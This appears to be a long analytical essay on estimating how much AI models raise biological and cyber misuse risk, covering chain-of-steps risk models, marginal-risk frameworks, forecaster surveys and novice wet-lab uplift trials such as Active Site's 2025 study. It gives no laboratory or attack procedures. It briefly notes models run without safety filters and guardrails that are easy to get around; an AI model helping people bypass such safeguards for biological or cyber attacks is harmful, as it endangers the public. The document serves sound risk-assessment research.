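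A reader of Olvera's essay who had worked with DNA thought Aum Shinrikyo was freakishly incompetent and a poor guide to the next group. The reader pointed instead to the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who carried out a more methodical attack in Oregon in 1984. Philip Egert, another of the book's reviewers, also suggested adding that case, which he called primitive. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes Aum as a key data point because there are so few cases. Including or leaving out one cult can therefore change a reader's impression.

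### Learning without a teacher

SecureBio's figures on degrees and competitions show that many people can learn laboratory work, but they do not show that many people can learn it alone. Students usually have an instructor who notices mistakes, equipment that someone else maintains, and exercises that earlier classes have completed. Jia and colleagues allow for this in their estimates at the lowest level, where working without supervision turns days into weeks. The effect could well be larger at higher levels, because a beginner working alone may repeat an error for months without realising it.

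The teenagers who work at home are better evidence because their situation is closer to an unsupervised attacker's. But people write about the home experiments that succeed, and hobbyists can choose projects that suit their abilities. They can also ask for help openly, which someone planning an attack cannot safely do.

Experienced scientists may misjudge how hard laboratory work is for a novice. SecureBio says its scientists have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, but people who have done something for years tend to forget how hard it was at first. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some personal knowledge is entirely unconscious, so scientists may not know which of their habits make an experiment succeed. If she is right, experienced scientists will underestimate how much a written procedure leaves out.

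The same doubt applies to her side. She trained as an economist and relies heavily on what weapons scientists told her, and people who spent their careers on difficult work have reason to stress its difficulty. Olvera also draws on interviews with scientists. The reader who objected to her essay had done such work and thought that basic coordination and first-year university chemistry would cover most of what she described. Since people with laboratory experience disagree, watching beginners try would be more useful.

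### What a trial should find

Suppose researchers gave beginners several weeks in a real laboratory, some with an AI model and the rest with only the internet. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, few people in either group would complete the work, and AI would add little. Those using the model would follow wrong advice without noticing. She also considers joining the stages a separate difficulty, so more people would manage single steps than a whole sequence.

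If Jia and colleagues are right, many beginners in both groups would learn the basic techniques within weeks, and failures would cluster where the work called for judgement. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the people with AI would do clearly better, because the model could put into words much of what a mentor would have taught them.

A small difference between the groups would therefore not settle the dispute. Almost everyone might have failed, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect, or almost everyone might have learned the basics unaided, which would support SecureBio and be much more worrying. To tell which happened, an assessor needs each group's success rate and some record of why people failed.

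*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that observers disagreed about why a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site found no significant overall difference. Some attributed the result to tacit knowledge, and others to the limits of the models of the time. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, think that a trial with more advanced models could find greater uplift. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is right, more accurate advice would remove some errors, but most beginners would still get stuck in the lab.

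## How AI help changes a risk estimate

If a trial shows that AI helps a few more beginners complete a difficult task, the added risk depends on how many people attempt an attack and what else the attack requires. In most published estimates, the assessor takes each group of attackers, multiplies its number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds, and adds up the results.

Suppose experts make 10 attempts a year and succeed 20% of the time, while novices make 1,000 attempts and succeed 0.1% of the time. (The figures in this and later examples are illustrative.) Experts account for 2 successes a year and novices for 1, so the assessor expects 3. If AI raises the novices' success rate to 1% and leaves the experts' rate unchanged, novices account for 10 successes and the total rises to 12.

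A novice with AI still fails 99 times out of 100, so a small trial would probably record no successes. Yet the number of successful attacks has quadrupled, and the novices' share has risen from a third to five-sixths. The result depends heavily on the number of attempts. If novices made only 10 attempts a year, the same tenfold increase in their success rate would raise the total from 2.01 to 2.1, a change too small to notice.

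*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a fuller version of this calculation to nine kinds of cyber attack. It multiplies the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a successful attack does. The AI available at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. All four factors contributed to the increase, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

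The inputs are uncertain. Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the nine cases. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### An attack as a chain of steps

Assessors often estimate an attack's chance of success by treating it as a series of steps that must all succeed and multiplying the chances of each step. If each of five steps has a 30% chance, the attack has a 0.24% chance (0.3⁵). If AI raises four of those steps to 90%, the attack's chance rises to about 20%, 81 times as high.

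| Chance at the fifth step, which AI does not help with | Whole attack without AI | Whole attack with the other four steps at 90% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 20% | 81-fold |
| 1% | 0.008% | 0.66% | 81-fold |

The increase is the same in both rows, but more than 99% of attempts in the second row still fail. Even if AI made the other four steps certain to succeed, the overall chance of success could not exceed 1%, because that is the chance of completing the step AI doesn't help with.

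A low cap can still allow frequent successes if there are many attempts. At 1,000 attempts a year, a 0.66% chance per attempt means six or seven successes a year, up from about one every twelve years. At 10 attempts a year, it means one every fifteen years.

Multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps also magnifies small improvements. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, used an OpenAI experiment in which people wrote plans with or without a chatbot, and treated the scores on five tasks as if they were chances of success. Their product was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. A relative improvement of about 28% at each step would produce that gap. But OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so much of the gap may be due to chance. A written plan's score is also a poor estimate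 of the chance of carrying it out. Walsh presents the exercise as theoretical and warns that chain models can oversimplify.

Multiplying the average success rates for each step is correct only if people who pass one step are no more likely than others to pass the next. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that people who manage a hard step may be unusually capable or willing to put in effort, which would help them with later steps too.

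Suppose a quarter of attackers pass each of the five steps 90% of the time and the rest pass each step 10% of the time. The average at each step is still 30%, but about 15% of attempts complete all five, compared with 0.24% in the original calculation. If AI raises everybody to 90% on four steps, the chance of completing all five reaches about 20%, the same as in the original calculation with AI. That is only a third higher than without AI, because the capable quarter already passed those steps 90% of the time. An assessor who multiplies averages can therefore underestimate the existing risk and greatly exaggerate what AI adds to it.

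The simple chain also allows an attacker only one try at each step. If each of the five steps has a 30% chance of success per try, an attacker who gets three tries at each has about a 66% chance of passing any one step and about a 12% chance of passing all five. An AI model that explains what went wrong could make the second and third tries more useful. Extra tries help less when each failure uses up scarce material or risks discovery.

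### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

The number of steps in an attack affects who is likely to complete it. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the greater biological threat comes from the many people with few resources or the few with a lot. In their model, attackers' power follows a power law, so weak attackers are very common and strong ones are rare. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, so it is close to zero for the weakest attackers, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty. If an attacker's chance at each step is p, the chance of completing all N steps is p^N.

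A simplified version with two kinds of attacker shows the effect. Suppose 1,000 weak attackers pass each step 30% of the time, 10 strong attackers pass each step 90% of the time, and each attacker tries once.

| Number of steps | Expected successes by weak attackers | Expected successes by strong attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.07 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 27 | 7.3 |

When an attack requires many steps, a successful one probably comes from a strong attacker, even though weak attackers are a hundred times as numerous. As steps disappear, weak attackers quickly become the more likely source. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern in their full model. When they made the steps unequal in difficulty, the hardest step limited attackers the most, which is the cap from the earlier example.

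If AI makes a step in an attack nearly certain to succeed for everyone, it has the same effect on the risk estimate as removing the step. In 2024 Walsh assumed that AI could not yet reliably replace a step in a biological attack. That assumption would now be wrong for cyberattacks, because AI agents can carry out much of the work.

An Effective Altruism Forum post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, attributes most biological risk to the many non-state groups and individuals. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because of technological limitations, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. This view is compatible with Sandberg and Nelson's result if AI shortens the chain enough. The claim about motives is hard to test because people who never had the means seldom leave evidence of what they would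 have done with them.

Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since warned that the focus on individuals leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined", in a passage Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. Leaving a group out of the sum amounts to assuming that it will never succeed. Righetti's model has separate estimates for three levels of education, which is better than lumping all attackers together, but it covers only individuals and very small groups.

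### Added risk, and the choice of baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that assessors should estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what attackers could already do without it. In the first example, the marginal risk is 9 successes a year, the 12 with AI minus the 3 without it.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The assessor describes the threat and the likely attackers, establishes how much risk exists without the model, identifies existing defences against that risk, gathers evidence of what the model adds, judges how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show an added risk from open-weight models,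 but did not conclude that the six were wrong.

They also judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, since attackers already had free tools and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. They judged the added risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open-weight models let non-experts make images of a specific person far more easily than photo-editing software had, and the available defences were weak.

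The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and should not be applied to current models. Kapoor and colleagues stated that they were assuming defenders would keep better access to the best tools and improvements in AI would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. A later assessor can therefore check whether those assumptions still hold.

The choice of baseline can change how much risk a model appears to add. An open-weight model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but little compared with a closed model whose guardrails are easy to get around. Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large total change. If five successive models each raise the novices' success rate by about 60%, the rate rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Total successes rise from 3 a year to 12, although the first model adds less than one. A developer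 deciding whether to release the next model needs to know what it adds to those already available, but a hospital or company that made its assumption about attackers' skill before any of these models existed needs to know the total change.

### What capability scores leave out

A benchmark score helps estimate only one part of the risk, the chance that a model's help will work. Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda, then at the technology company Cisco, argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that assessors must also consider whether attackers will adopt the model and how much harm they would do with it. Attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little expertise or helps them evade defences. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many more people it enables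 to carry out attacks.

Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models write such emails well and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. An industry group saw a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not what held phishers back, so AI had improved a step in the chain that was already easy. They acknowledge that adoption may have been slow. Counts of reported attacks would also miss any improvement in how convincing the emails were.

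Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three leading models of 2024 on 100 requests for help with individual hacking tasks. The models complied about 90% of the time and gave a correct answer roughly half the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because the help mostly sped up known techniques and users needed technical knowledge to benefit from it.

That second reason is itself an assumption about attackers' skill, and it has held up poorly. According to ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up and coming hackers*, Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI can now do work for less sophisticated attackers after a break-in that used to require technical knowledge. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had said that near-future models could change their rating. They also acknowledged the objection that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which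 abilities will become dangerous. They replied that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities. This is true, but the speed of the change is a reason to keep testing abilities that attackers do not yet seem to use. A capability score can't establish the risk, but a sharp rise in one is a good reason to re-examine the factors it omits.

### Attempts and defences also change

In the first example, AI changed only the novices' success rate. In practice the other numbers would probably change too.

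Skill and motive may be linked. If, as Schneier argues, long training instils ethics as well as skill, people who gain the ability without the training may be more willing to use it. An assessor who assumed that they would attack as rarely as experts do would then expect too few attempts. Righetti, by contrast, estimates that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Schneier and Righetti could both be right, because people with less training may be more willing to attack but seldom try what they think is beyond them. There is little public evidence either way, and Righetti notes that experts disagree about how common the motive is.

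If perceived difficulty deters people, attempts should rise when success looks easier. Righetti assumes that if AI became a capable coach, attempts would double among the less trained groups and stay the same among people with doctorates. RAND's hacking study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, offers a hint of how this might happen. AI helped novices most at the start, and the researchers think it gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Nearly all participants still failed the harder exercises, with or without AI.

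More attempts can raise the risk even if the success rate stays the same. If novices in the first example made 3,000 attempts at the old success rate of 0.1%, total successes would rise from 3 to 5. If their success rate also rose to 1%, the total would be 32, compared with the 12 that the assessor got by assuming the number of attempts wouldn't change.

Defenders use AI as well. Schneier expects enormous benefits from models that find and repair flaws in software, and Kapoor and colleagues want assessors to anticipate such defensive responses. If better defences halved every attacker's chance of success after AI had helped the novices, the total would fall from 12 to 6, still twice the original figure. Some defenders will also gain less than others, since an organisation that takes months to install a repair benefits little from finding the flaw sooner.

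A defence aimed at a single step can do more. In the chain where AI has raised four steps to 90%, reducing the chance at the fifth from 30% to 3% cuts the chance of a successful attack from 20% to 2%. The defender does not have to undo AI's help with the other four. This works only if attackers cannot bypass the step, so Sandberg and Nelson recommend making steps both difficult and hard to bypass.

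## Trials in which beginners did laboratory work with AI help

To estimate biological risk, assessors need to know how often beginners succeed at laboratory work with and without AI, and for a long time they had to guess. The best measurement so far comes from Active Site, an American non-profit that put 153 beginners in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to AI did not significantly increase the number who completed a set of tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence.

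### Eight weeks without a teacher

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked four hours a day, five days a week, for up to 156 hours in total. Staff trained them in safety and otherwise told them only what they had to produce. The laboratory had all the necessary equipment and materials, but participants had to find a procedure, learn to use the machines, and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

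The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the filters cannot explain the result. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI before learning which group they were in. Four people in the internet-only group later said they had occasionally used AI to study, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

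Hong and colleagues pre-registered the trial, recording beforehand that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. These precautions make it hard for researchers to bias the result, even unintentionally, by switching to a more flattering measure or judging one group more leniently.

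### What the beginners managed

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do this well or better by chance about three times in four.

The AI group did slightly better at four of the five individual tasks, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

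| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (preparatory) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (additional) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This is still weak evidence by itself, because people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a random selection, and researchers who test several tasks are more likely to find a difference in one of them by chance.

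Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. At every step except the last one in molecular cloning, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who reaches the sixth step of a task has also completed the first five. A few extra people who get started can therefore put a group ahead at every later step. In a statistical model that accounts for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

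More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to keep cells growing. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult, because people usually learn from a mentor how to work sterilely and judge cells by eye. The result supports Jia and colleagues, who think that people overrate inexperience as a barrier. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was also right to expect that more people would manage single steps than a whole sequence. The results least support Brent and McKelvey's view, since the group with AI, using mid-2025 models, did not do clearly better than the group without it.

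Success was also concentrated in a few people. In the internet group, 6.6% managed both cloning and virus production, compared with the roughly 2% (18% of 12%) expected if success at one had nothing to do with success at the other. Multiplying the average success rates would therefore have underestimated the number of beginners who managed both by a factor of three, which is the problem Righetti raised with that method.

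### What nine completions can rule out

So few participants finished that one or two people could have changed the main result. If two more members of the AI group had finished, that group would have outperformed the comparison group.

The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it to about two and a half times what it was without AI.

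Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would finish without AI and 40% with it, far more than did. They calculate that, at the completion rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

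The trial does rule out a very large effect. If AI had given beginners a 27% chance of finishing, as the typical forecaster expected, the chance of four or fewer completions among 77 people would have been about one in a million. An assessor can therefore be confident that the models of mid-2025 did not enable even a quarter of beginners like these to do the work in eight weeks, but the data do not show that the models made no difference.

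Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in another statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability that the effect is positive. This estimate deserves some caution because they turned to the analysis when completions were so low and had not registered it as a main result, but it draws on many more than nine successes. A modest benefit seems to be the best guess.

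A modest benefit would not change a risk estimate much. In the earlier example, where experts carry out 2 successful attacks a year and novices carry out 1, multiplying the novices' successes by 1.42 raises the total from 3 to 3.4. Multiplying them by 2.62 raises it to 4.6, far below the 12 that a tenfold increase would produce.

An assessor cannot apply these ratios directly to a whole attack. The work was easier than a real attack because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous process, and the researchers had simplified some tasks, especially cloning. But participants also had to stop after eight weeks, whereas an attacker could take months. The AI group tended to be further along, so more time might have widened the gap.

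### What forecasters had expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome before the results were in. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the beginners would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI.

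The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% without AI and 16% with it. The virologists were furthest off, expecting 30% of beginners to finish without AI, more than four times the actual share, and 40% to finish with it. This fits the suspicion that experienced scientists misjudge what novices find hard, and suggests that assessors shouldn't rely on specialists alone to estimate what beginners can do. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the three groups could be due to chance.

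Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

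The forecasters also considered a hypothetical later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate for the outbreak rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold improvement in laboratory success only about doubled the estimated risk. This makes sense if they thought other obstacles, such as a lack of motive or materials, would still hold most attackers back. Accidents could also cause an outbreak, and they don't depend on beginners. These numbers are opinions, and before the actual trial many of the same forecasters had been wrong about something much easier to measure.

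### Unpractised hands or bad advice

The success rates do not show why people failed. In molecular cloning, the cause at first seemed clearly to be a lack of hand skills. Participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method before starting the hands-on work. Hong and colleagues' data suggested that nearly everyone in the AI group who reached that stage had chosen correctly, and that most then failed at the bench.

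Rodriguez and colleagues checked this against participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that many participants had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

| AI group, molecular cloning | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Chose correctly, according to the original coding | 56 |
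| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate for the hands-on step was 21% if 56 people had chosen correctly, but 41% if only 29 had, which makes the bench work look much less difficult. Roughly half of the people who requested materials had failed before their manual skill mattered, at a stage where a chatbot ought to be most useful.

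Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate "could be as high as" 41%. They are right to hedge, because people who made the right choices may also have been more careful in their lab work, and those who chose wrongly might have failed anyway. If all 60 had chosen well and succeeded at the same rate, which is a generous assumption, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%.

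Even that would have had a limited effect on the main result. Only 18% of the AI group succeeded at virus production, which the core workflow required. If everyone had succeeded at cloning and nothing else had changed, completions could have risen from 5% to 18% at most. It is unclear whether better advice would also have helped with virus production.

Other evidence from the trial does point to a shortage of practical know-how. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues think demonstrations may convey some techniques better than text. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

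The way people used the models may have been part of the problem. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment can be easier to interpret than a beginner's description. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site found no sign of this in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, but nobody in the trial had much experience.

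Bad advice and lack of skill are hard to separate, because an experienced biologist would have caught many of the mistakes. The recount supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that beginners cannot tell whether a model's advice is correct. But it also gives reason to doubt that this barrier will last, since a beginner does not need to catch errors that the model no longer makes.

By 2026 the models had stopped making several of their earlier mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models had coped much less well with poorly written questions, which beginners often write. Their expectation of greater uplift is therefore reasonable, but they re-tested the models without running a new trial with people. A re-test can show that a model now gives a better answer to a question from 2025. It can't show whether the person who asked the question would have followed that answer or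 carried out the experiment correctly.

### Two more encouraging results for AI

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a routine three-day procedure. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

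On the first attempt, three people with AI completed all three days, compared with one person without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A final laboratory test confirmed that three people in the AI group and two in the other had made the intended product.

These numbers are far too small to show that AI helped. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about one time in four. Experts also gave hints to people who got stuck, so the success rates are weak evidence of what beginners can do alone. The Los Alamos researchers call the results consistent with uplift and say measuring it would take more participants.

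The pilot was more useful for what the researchers saw while people worked. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The later model did not have this problem, but some people complained that reading its long answers slowed them down. The researchers concluded that studies like this should concentrate on recording how people go wrong, and they doubt that formal significance tests are worth pursuing. That goes too far, since a careful description of ten people cannot show how much AI changes success rates. But detailed records do matter, because the recount of Active Site's data would have been impossible without the participants' notebooks and saved conversations.

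The pilot's researchers also recommend tasks that very few people can complete without AI. If most people succeed without it, AI can't raise the success rate much. Active Site had the opposite problem, because its workflow was so hard that hardly anyone in either group completed it. A trial with a few dozen people per group probably needs a task of intermediate difficulty or a series of increasingly difficult tasks.

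The UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, states in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that, in internal studies, "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (hands-on work with biological or chemical materials) when they have access to an AI model. People who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed.

The Institute's statement may be consistent with Active Site's result. Four novices with AI also succeeded at Active Site's hard workflow, but five succeeded without it. The Institute's statement gives no success rates and has no comparison group, so readers cannot tell how many of its novices would have succeeded with a search engine.

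The Institute may also have set different tasks, allowed more time or given clearer instructions. Any of these could raise the success rate, but the public account does not describe them. Newer models are a less likely explanation, because the Institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, only weeks after Active Site finished.

The Institute's finding about heavier users is harder to interpret, because at Active Site people who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The Active Site estimate was imprecise, though, and is consistent with a moderate benefit from heavier use. The Institute's pattern also doesn't prove that using the model caused the success, since persistent people probably ask more questions and also repeat more failed experiments. Researchers could separate the effects of AI use and persistence by randomly assigning some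 participants to receive more training in using AI.

The Institute has tested more than 30 leading systems, so its statement is a reason to take laboratory uplift seriously. For now, though, the statement is weaker evidence for a risk estimate than a trial with published numbers. The Institute says it hopes to release more of these results.

### Lessons for the next trial

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published five lessons from the Active Site trial, written by one of the people who ran it.

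The trial cost $1.9 million. METR says this is in the same range as the cost of two well-known biology benchmarks, roughly $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Finding people who could run the trial was harder than paying for it. Four staff worked on it for more than a year, designing the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so METR wants permanent teams that can repeat such trials, perhaps every six months.

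Developers would rely on benchmarks between trials, and each new trial would show whether the benchmarks were still reliable. METR says this is acceptable only if a release can be reversed, which rules out open-weight models.

METR also says that adding another AI model to a trial is easy once the participants are in place. That is true if everyone in the AI group can use it, as at Active Site. Comparing models would require a separate group for each, and the 2025 trial was already too small to measure the effect of having any AI at all. A trial with 500 people would cost around $6 million if costs rose in proportion, but it should cost less because most of the costs are fixed.

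A trial can underestimate the eventual risk if participants are slow to learn how to get the best from a model, or if other companies later build tools that make the model more useful. METR acknowledges that trials might also overestimate the risk, and nobody yet knows which error is larger. METR recommends publishing the methods in full and collecting predictions beforehand, as Active Site did.

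The trial also tested only novices. METR thinks researchers should start designing studies of whether AI helps teams of experts do something new. These studies will be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and new research can't be graded against a standard answer. Many assessors worry more about experts than about novices, so the lack of evidence about experts may be the most important gap.

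METR thinks developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Good safeguards take months to develop, so a company that waits for a worrying result would have to delay a release or go ahead without adequate protection.

Active Site has already recruited for new trials. Its *Humanities Research Fellow* advertisement offered eight weeks of paid work from 26 June 2026 to people with minimal biology experience. According to another version, *Summer Humanities Fellow*, participants would work with or without AI for the whole project, and everyone would have internet search. Its *Research Protocol Technician* advertisement offered a further eight weeks, ending on 20 November. Active Site says in a notice for a research training programme, MATS's *Active Site*, that it expects "a rich dataset" from its 2026 study of novices.

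Active Site does not appear to have published any results from these rounds yet. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Half of the 2025 participants had a background in biological subjects, so if the new trial includes many humanities graduates, a low success rate would not necessarily mean that the models had failed to improve. The first comparison to look at is between the new trial's own two groups.

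## Tests of biological planning, troubleshooting and automation

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so researchers more often test how much AI helps with biology desk work, such as answering technical questions and writing plans. In 2024, RAND had small teams plan fictional biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. That same year, the OpenAI experiment that Walsh drew on tested 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates, and also found no significant gain. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

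### Beginners with AI against experts without it

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found much larger gains with 2025 models. Beginners worked on eight sets of tasks with several leading models or with the internet alone. Six sets were multiple-choice or short-answer questions. The other two involved longer work such as writing code, and people had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

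Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the questions over two months, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long task each. Switching keeps differences in ability between people in the first group from affecting the comparison, but the results for six of the eight sets depend on those ten people. Some participants had experience testing AI models, so an ordinary beginner might benefit less from using AI.

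The study reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. Beginners with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong, on questions that experts also found hard.

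Four of the sets had scores from experts who could use the internet but not AI, and the beginners with AI outscored them on three. The beginners scored 41.3% against the experts' 31.0% on a test about human pathogens, and 27.7% against 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The experts did better in molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%. The comparison probably favors the beginners somewhat, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

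AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where people without it averaged 58% and people with it 53%. Everyone received the most relevant published paper. The researchers suspect that finding this paper is normally much of the work, and that providing it left less for AI to add. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

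### Why the models did better alone

On most of the sets, the models scored higher by themselves than beginners did with their help:

| Task set | Beginners with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

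Part of the gap comes from comparing beginners with the best model on each set. The beginners could choose among several models but had no way of knowing which was best. On the pathogen test, where the table gives the average model's score, the gap disappears.

The beginners also discarded good answers. About 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing the answers of different models. Checking only helps a person who can recognise the right answer. If a model gets 49% of questions right, and a beginner replaces half of its answers, chosen more or less at random, with guesses that are right 5% of the time, the combined score is 27%. These figures are illustrative, but the result is close to the 25.3% that beginners with AI scored in molecular biology.

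Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that beginners cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and these results suggest that they often can't tell when it is right either. When participants said they were completely certain of an answer, those with AI averaged about 45% accuracy and those without it averaged about 35%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, beginners with AI outscored the best model by itself. The researchers attribute this to the back-and-forth between person and model. However, a few participants had found the exam's questions posted in full online, and the researchers ended that part of the study early, so the result is weak evidence that a beginner adds to what the model can do alone.

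Participants most often named explanations and finding information as the most useful help. The researchers' analysis pointed to error correction instead. AI was linked to a rise of 37 percentage points in the share of responses that corrected a major error, although the interval runs from 6 to 67. If that is right, people may not notice the help that matters most to them, so asking them how useful a model was would be a poor way to measure uplift.

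Nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' guardrails. Some of their questions may not have triggered them.

### Protocols and troubleshooting

The UK AI Security Institute had people write a protocol (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment), a task closer to laboratory work. Non-experts who used leading models to write one for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

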